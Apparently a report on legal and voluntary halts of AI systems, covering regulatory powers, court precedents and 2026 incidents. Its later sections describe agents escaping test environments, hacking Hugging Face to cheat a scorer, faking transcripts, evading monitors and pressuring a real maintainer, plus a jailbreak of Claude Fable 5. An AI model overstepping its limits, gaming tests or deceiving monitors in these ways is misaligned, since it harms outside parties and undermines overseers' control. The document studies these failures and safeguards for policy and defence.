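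This dispute shows a weakness of relying on general laws. The FDA can put a drug trial on hold over missing information, but California had to sue, and OpenAI could keep operating in the meantime. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models on 25 September but resumed on 1 October, the day after Bonta served the subpoena.

These are allegations, and OpenAI has not yet answered them in court. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked the company for comment but reported no reply. California normally gives defendants 30 days from service to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

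Bonta wants an injunction, abatement of the alleged nuisance, surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted eighty losses of control, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would owe about $88 million. The injunction would probably affect OpenAI's conduct more than either sum would.

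The state could ask for a preliminary injunction before trial. California's courts make this easier for the government than federal courts do. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public body sues under a law that specifically allows injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, which a developer ordered to stop training might be able to show.

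Many such cases settle. OpenAI and the state could ask the judge to enter agreed terms as a judgment, much like an FDA consent decree. The terms could include outside inspections and conditions for resuming particular tests. The judge could keep control of the case, and intentionally breaking the injunction would expose OpenAI to further penalties. Such a judgment would be stronger than the 2025 agreement because Bonta could return to the same judge instead of starting a new lawsuit.

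An attorney general can also demand that a company stop. In January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter because people were using its Grok model to make sexual images of women and children without consent. The letter gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Such a letter has no legal force of its own, but it warns the company of a lawsuit. The warning was more credible in this case because California law clearly prohibits child sexual abuse material, whereas no statute as clearly prohibits an AI system from deceiving its overseers.

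| Power | What it can stop | Trigger | Speed | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model on the EU market | "Necessary and appropriate" | Probably months, if an evaluation comes first | Not specified |
| EU interim measures | The same | Urgent risk and a prima facie violation | Possibly days | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 79 | An AI system in one country | Violation found by an evaluation | Up to 15 working days after the finding, then a ban | Compliance with the Act |
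| GDPR, Article 58 | Processing of personal data | Breach of data-protection law | Days in an urgent case | Compliance, or expiry of an urgent order |
| Export licensing letter | Access by foreign nationals | Security risk, as judged by Commerce | Immediate | A licence or withdrawal of the letter |
| FTC injunction | An unfair or deceptive practice | Likely violation, shown to a judge | Days to months | The court's terms |
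| California injunction | An unfair practice or public nuisance | Likely violation, shown to a judge | Days to months | The court's terms |

### Free speech

A developer could argue that a U.S. order to halt a model violates the First Amendment because the model produces text that people have a right to read. If a judge found the order to be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, the government would have to meet one of the most demanding tests in constitutional law.

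Export controls on software have faced First Amendment challenges before. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for encryption software were an unconstitutional prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That argument is weaker for a model's weights, because people cannot exchange ideas by reading billions of numbers.

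Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Even if other courts treat output as speech, the government has two good precedents. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution. The closure stopped book sales, but the state had acted on conduct unrelated to the books. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that would shut down a video service with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted the government's concern about data collection.

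These cases suggest that an order is much easier to defend if it responds to what a model does rather than what it says. Hacking a server is not speech merely because an agent writes code to do it. An order against a model for giving dangerous answers would be harder to defend, and one against a model for its political opinions would probably fail.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory power to punish or suppress views they dislike. Such abuse is hard to detect in an export letter, because Commerce need not publish evidence of a fault. If officials had to identify the dangerous behaviour and quickly defend the order before a judge, courts could more easily uphold honest orders and expose retaliatory ones.

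### Agency authority

A developer can also argue that Congress never authorised the halt. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. An agency that uses an old statute to switch off a widely used model is vulnerable under both decisions.

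The argument over export controls would be about what counts as an export. Commerce has long advised that a cloud provider does not export software merely by renting computing power to foreigners. A developer could add that someone who sends a question to a hosted model never receives the model. Commerce could answer that the output may contain controlled technology. Its rules also restrict services that Americans provide to certain foreign weapons and intelligence programmes, and the Institute for Law & AI describes the definition of such support as extremely broad. Commerce's arguments work for a model that helps a foreign army build missiles, but they do little to justify halting a model because it deceives its own developer.

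Critics of Biden's reporting order made a similar objection, arguing that the Defense Production Act concerns production, not restriction. The institute thought this objection legally dubious when applied to a reporting requirement. It would be stronger against an order to stop work, which the Act does not explicitly authorize.

The government's best reply is that stopping one model for a few weeks is a much smaller decision than reorganising an industry, which was the issue in *West Virginia*. Judges may also hesitate to overrule officials on national security, though appeals to it do not always succeed. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a statute on international emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. State attorneys general largely avoid this objection because they ask a court to decide, under laws that already allow injunctions, but this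 route is slower to start.

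## Halts of AI systems so far, ordered and voluntary

Italy has forced a company to take an AI product out of service through a data-protection order, California through a driving permit, and the US Commerce Department through an export directive. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own systems without an order. These voluntary halts are the better guide to misaligned behaviour, because the most important ordered halt concerned misuse.

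### ChatGPT in Italy

In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

The Garante relied mainly on four wider complaints. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting it to train models, and did not check that users were at least 13, as its own terms required. The chatbot also made false statements about people. The Garante could establish most of this without the company's records, by reading OpenAI's website and trying the product. It could act alone because OpenAI had no European headquarters yet.

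On 11 April, the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to get the order lifted. The company had to publish a proper privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, choose a valid legal basis for that use, and ask users their age. A publicity campaign and a full age-verification system could come later. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

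This is the clearest restart rule in any AI halt so far, because OpenAI knew which requirements it had to meet before restarting and which could wait. Nobody knew how to stop ChatGPT from inventing facts about people, so the Garante instead asked for a way to have false statements corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. Such a correction process would not work for a model that deceives its overseers, because they would not know they had anything to report.

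The investigation continued for another 20 months while the service ran. It ended in December 2024 with a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

It is hard to say what harm the four-week halt did. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. They first found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In a later version of their paper, with more data, less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The economists also found that more Italians used tools to bypass internet blocks, so some probably kept using the chatbot.

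### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October after finding that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, and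 had not mentioned the dragging aloud because they were relying on the video to show it.

The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. The DMV told the company how to apply for reinstatement and said it would not approve it until Cruise had met the department's requirements. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars in other states too. In November, it recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned.

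Cruise understood the technical fault and had a repair within about five weeks, but it never got its driverless permits back. In November 2024, it admitted filing a false report to a federal agency about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis the next month, citing cost and competition.

The DMV could test new software much more easily than it could test whether Cruise would be open about the next crash. An AI law should therefore make withholding information a separate ground for a halt. A halt on that ground could end once the regulator has direct access to the developer's incident logs and no longer depends on the company's account.

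### Why the government stopped Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone.

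The stated danger was misuse. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards. The administration did not accuse either model of deceiving its overseers or acting outside its authority.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, which Anthropic describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

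The government presented its evidence verbally, according to Maldonado, and the public accounts conflict. White House adviser David Sacks reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic said it had never received details of a jailbreak that produced a harmful result. Both accounts could be true if the two sides disagreed about whether finding those vulnerabilities was harmful. A written order with findings of fact would have shown where they disagreed. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

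Anthropic's main reply was that weaker models could do the same. It found that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. If the result is right, switching off Fable 5 prevented almost no harm from this technique.

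Anthropic also said the technique had reached only a deliberate safety buffer. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block dangerous requests. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a prompt that gets past them will usually still be harmless. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work within this buffer. Anthropic said it knew of no universal jailbreak, which would be far more serious because it would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

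The government's best argument rests on what a wider bypass could have exposed, not on what the Amazon researchers found. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. A bypass found almost immediately might have been the first of several, and a wider one could have given those abilities to anyone with an account. That risk would justify a halt of a few days while engineers tried to widen the bypass and ran the same prompts on other models, but it is a weak justification for keeping a general product off for nearly three weeks.

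### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies before the safer version came back. That order makes sense when the danger is misuse, because vetting the users removes most of it, but it would be a mistake with a misaligned model, which could misbehave for a trusted hospital as easily as for a criminal.

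Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for Fable 5. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. But it also produces more false positives, which interrupt people doing ordinary coding and debugging.

A 99 percent block offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. The 99 percent figure covers only a technique that everyone involved already knew about, so it is little guide to how often a new technique would be blocked.

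The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This is reassuring about the restart but makes the halt harder to understand, because if the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear what had to be shown about the new classifier.

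The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Maldonado notes that the two sides settled the matter in private letters and published no standard for imposing or lifting the controls.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. Outsiders cannot tell whether the halt ended because of these promises, the classifier or CAISI's tests. That uncertainty is particularly damaging because Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance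 or autonomous warfare. There is no public evidence that this influenced Commerce, but without published criteria for the halt, outsiders cannot rule it out.

Fable 5 went offline without warning to customers, who British lawmakers said included hospitals, companies and researchers. Maldonado expects buyers to split their work between suppliers, and fears that developers will be less open about vulnerabilities if openness leads to a recall. She proposes that the government first tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe. That would have been a better way to handle the Amazon report. It would be riskier for misaligned behaviour, because the model could keep misbehaving while the developer worked on a fix, even if no attacker had learned of the fault.

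### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's first known halt of 2026 concerned a model its own staff were using. The company had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff told the model to post the results of one task only on an internal channel. The model instead spent an hour getting round the restrictions on its test environment and posted them on a public website, because it was following the benchmark's instructions. On another task, according to the paper, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and hid what it was doing from a security scanner.

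OpenAI's evaluations before deployment had missed this behaviour. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, so nobody had seen what a more persistent one would do. OpenAI withdrew access based on a few incidents in its own logs, without having to convince anyone else. It then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. Because a series of steps could be unacceptable even if each one looked acceptable, it also added a monitor that reviews the whole series and can pause the work.

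Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, which failed only because it timed out. An outside examiner might have rated that action as more severe.

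The replay was a sensible but limited test. According to a note to the post, the model would not necessarily attempt the same action again, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild the situations perfectly. If the action did not recur in the replay, that could therefore mean that the repair had worked or that the model happened not to attempt it that time. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later, on 20 July, that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

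### The attack on Hugging Face

That reassurance covered one model in one kind of use. On the same day, OpenAI's investigators linked other models to the attack on Hugging Face. The company had not applied its monitoring to these models' hacking tests.

The attack followed a restart of testing that had failed within days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the next incident did not understand why this mattered. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents crashed an internal service. Security staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. By 8 July, agents were talking to each other and using the internet again.

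Staff had repaired the damaged service without finding out what the agents had been doing with it. This left the underlying cause unaddressed, as in OSHA's example of cleaning up spilled oil without fixing the leak.

Over the next few days, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then attacked OpenAI's own research systems. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part. A security alert on 19 July exposed the activity, and OpenAI disclosed its role two days later.

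The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Some agents continued even after finding the answer they needed, on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check how they had got it.

Other agents recognised the activity as hacking and refused to join. An examiner deciding on a restart should consider that one agent may behave well where another running the same model does not. If one run in 50 goes wrong, an examiner who watches ten runs has an 82 percent chance of seeing no failure.

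### The first pause

OpenAI immediately stopped all jobs in its research systems that used its most advanced models and could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company also quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the attack, so the best evidence remained available.

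OpenAI had another reason besides the attack. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reports that this internal policy committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered the news of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

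Restarting job by job is a good way to stage a restart, because harmless jobs don't have to wait for dangerous ones. When OpenAI moved Astra's work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety research, which a total ban on internal use would also have stopped.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping its models in future. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

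The rule rightly requires the people who want to continue to show that the alert is wrong, much as airlines had to show that the 787's batteries were safe. It is also easy to apply, since a mistaken pause delays only one run for a short time. But it depends on tired or busy staff stopping their own colleagues' work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, whereas OpenAI's own account calls fully autonomous shutdown a goal.

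As evidence for its repairs, OpenAI said its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after studying the attack, so they are better evidence about a repeat of the July attack than about a different failure. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, which will tempt any developer to narrow it later.

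### The second pause

A different failure occurred on 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. A model working on an information-search task used a configuration error to reach the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. An automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again on 25 September. Kahn reports that before resuming, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. In a statement quoted by AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again.

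Training resumed on 1 October, after six days, with internet access barred. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had red-teamed its systems by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI had also red-teamed its systems during the first pause, but that did not prevent the September escape.

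The public learned of the 1 October restart on 23 October. On 28 September, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The paper described a full safety case as something to aspire to. A full safety case is a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Publishing even an incomplete one before the restart would have let outsiders judge the decision to resume.

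By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. That is much faster than two and a half hours, if it works when needed. But the 35 seconds begin only once a person or system gives the instruction, so slow detection could still leave a model running for much longer.

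### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Nolan, Anthropic said this happened because the model still treated its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the real internet.

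During the pause and the months before it, Anthropic blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. It also built a system that stops attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task first is safer than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, though it will interrupt more harmless work.

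Anthropic disclosed its pause only around the beginning of September. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The dates suggest that Anthropic's pause had already begun by then. A duty to report halts to a regulator within a day or two would prevent such confusion and warn other developers that might have the same fault.

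### When a company judges its own restart

OpenAI resumed work twice after repairs that proved inadequate. Agents regained internet access within about three days of the July repairs, and another agent escaped about six weeks after the first pause ended. Each time, the company itself had decided what to fix and whether it was fixed.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The September escape was much milder than the attack on Hugging Face, and the company disclosed it and stopped training within a week. New models also behave in ways that old tests do not cover, so some failures are likely after a restart, no matter who approves it. The Boeing 787's battery fault also recurred under one of the world's most experienced regulators.

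The 787's enclosure was built to contain another battery failure, but when OpenAI's first barrier failed in September, the automatic stop behind it also failed. A restart criterion should therefore include a live test of the off switch, at a time the examiner chooses.

Outsiders might also have found more of the weaknesses. In a separate pilot earlier in 2026, the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October the two groups had not verified the repairs. The pilot shows that OpenAI's own staff had missed serious problems, though it does not prove that the two groups would have prevented the September escape.

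A short period without incidents is no substitute for such a review. Suppose escapes like September's would happen every six weeks on average if OpenAI changed nothing. The chance of two weeks without one would then be e^(−2/6), or 72 percent. The chance of seeing none would fall to 5 percent only after about 18 weeks. Deliberate attacks on the system produce evidence much faster, provided the attackers are skilled and do not answer to the people who want to restart it.

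A company can also change the rules that would require it to stop. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, soon after Astra triggered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In February, Anthropic had softened its own commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). There may be good reasons for both changes, since rules written for weaker models become outdated. But both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and competing for the same customers, so each had a strong reason to prefer a rule it could satisfy quickly.

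Voluntary halts still have a major advantage in speed. OpenAI could act on its own logs within hours, while a regulator would have learned about the attack days later and then had to prove its case. The law should probably let developers stop for any reason but require an outside check before they restart after a serious incident. A developer might then hesitate to call a halt it could not end alone. To prevent that, the law should require the check after any serious incident, whether or not the developer stopped.

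### The antitrust suit over a joint slowdown

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government in July to help create a way to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. If all developers paused together, none would lose customers to the others. But the calls for a joint slowdown have led to an antitrust suit.

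American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that competition would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

The companies have two better defences. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt their rivals. The July letter asked the government to act. Companies may also reach the same decision separately. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that parallel conduct does not support a claim without facts that suggest an agreement, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the same summer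 would not be enough by themselves.

These defences would probably protect what the companies have said in public, but not a private promise to stop training until a rival was ready. Even a weak suit gives their lawyers a reason to discourage such talks, including useful ones about a fault that several models share. A halting order avoids this problem because the government makes the decision. A legislature that wants developers to coordinate voluntary halts should give them an explicit exemption, limited to safety and supervised by the regulator.

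| Halt | Trigger | Evidence | What stopped, and for how long | Work during the halt | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Suspected breaches of data-protection law | OpenAI's notices and the chatbot's output | The service in Italy, four weeks | A published list of changes | The Garante accepted the changes |
| Cruise, 2023 | A crash and withheld information | Video and the DMV's own findings | Driverless cars in California, permanently | Software recall and new management | Nothing, since the driverless permits never returned |
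| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A reported way round safeguards | One report, which officials presented verbally | Both models worldwide, 14 days for some Mythos 5 users and 19 for Fable 5 | New classifier and government tests | A private settlement without published criteria |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Unauthorised actions during internal use | OpenAI's logs | Staff access, for an undisclosed period | New tests, training and monitoring | OpenAI's replay test |
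| OpenAI's first pause, July to August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | OpenAI's investigation and tests | Some training for two weeks, other jobs for longer | Stronger isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's decision, job by job |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Another escape and a failed automatic stop | OpenAI's incident report | Training of its most capable models, six days | Repairs and red-teaming by AI agents | OpenAI's decision |
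| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | Two incidents involving unauthorised actions | Anthropic's account of the incidents | Some training, several weeks | Automatic blocking and less internet access | Anthropic's decision |

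## Whether the cause of misaligned behaviour can be found and a fix verified

OpenAI and Anthropic judged their own repairs before they ended their pauses in 2026. A regulator making that decision would have to find out why the model misbehaved and whether the repair had worked. Investigators have made some progress in finding causes, especially when they could run the faulty model again. Checking a repair is harder, because a model can pass a test and still misbehave in ordinary use.

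### Reading the agents' records

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, investigating the Hugging Face attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

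At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI supplied a much wider set. To check whether the new set was nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95 percent of the messages. A regulator could use the same check on the records any developer hands over.

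Much of how the attack came about is clear from the records. The agents were taking a hacking test whose creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found each other through a shared software store, and began working together. They soon worked out how to generate the answers, but they wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would check their methods, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the scorer.

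The agents' motives are harder to establish. The investigators had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label the reasons each had written down. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

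The AI system was also poorly suited to the analysis because it was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running the same model made up about 5 percent of the attackers. When one agent sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR noticed no outright lies from the model but could not rule them out. The investigators had little choice but to use AI because most transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. Even with AI, the analysis cost about $400,000 in computing. A regulator could reduce the problem by using another developer's model and having people recheck a random sample of its work.

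Agents also faked commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, to fool the scorer. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it might have missed better ones. An examiner should therefore compare transcripts with network and server logs that the model cannot alter.

The inquiry did not identify the root cause. About 95 percent of the attackers ran an internal research model, which METR could not query because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training or how to correct it. One researcher suggested that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases and that this had carried over, but testing this was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that it noted every removal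 important to its conclusions.

OpenAI can act on what METR did find by removing impossible tasks and separating the agents. But that would leave in place whatever led the model to attack an outside company to pass a test, and a different obstacle might trigger the same behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations of serious incidents to examine how such motives arise from training and deployment. To do that, an examiner needs the right to run the stored model in isolation and to see how the developer trained it. OpenAI stored the weights securely, which preserves the evidence but does not give an examiner access to it.

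### Rerunning a model with the facts changed

The UK AI Security Institute could run the model it was investigating. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of the institute's hacking test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its written reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise.

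The obvious explanation is that the model attacked because it thought nobody was real. If so, the fix would be to tell the model clearly who is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

On a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI system without internet access simulated the outside world's responses. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm anyone and whether the exercise allowed it.

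With about four added details, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 details. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples (12 percent). With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

This is good evidence against the obvious explanation, because the new information changed the model's answers but not its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues favour another explanation, "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. An investigator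 should therefore not accept a model's written reasons as the cause of what it did.

The replays were themselves simulations, and if Mythos 5 detected this, its persistence is less alarming than it looks. The researchers left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often. Mythos 5's answers treated the maintainer as real, which suggests that it did not detect the simulation. It still may have, since a model might answer a question from the facts in front of it and yet act on a suspicion that the whole situation is artificial.

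Like METR's investigation, the institute's did not extend to the model's training. Its researchers think Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would have needed detailed information about that training to find out.

Replays also reduce the number of runs needed to test a repair. If a type of attack occurs in one run out of 43, an unrepaired model has a 36 percent chance of completing another 43 runs without that attack. But Mythos 5 attacked every time it was replayed from just before the attack, so an examiner using such replays could tell within a few dozen runs whether a repair had any effect.

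That result would apply to only one situation, so the examiner also needs to test others. The institute built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model working on a hacking exercise could attack people unconnected with the exercise, and ran them on eight models. Several other models made similar attacks, so a substitute for a halted model could easily have the same fault.

Developers can also search their own records to see how far a fault extends, but a first search may miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. The company then found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that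 showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe. This result is reassuring, though less so because the reviewer was also a Claude model.

### A fault traced to its training

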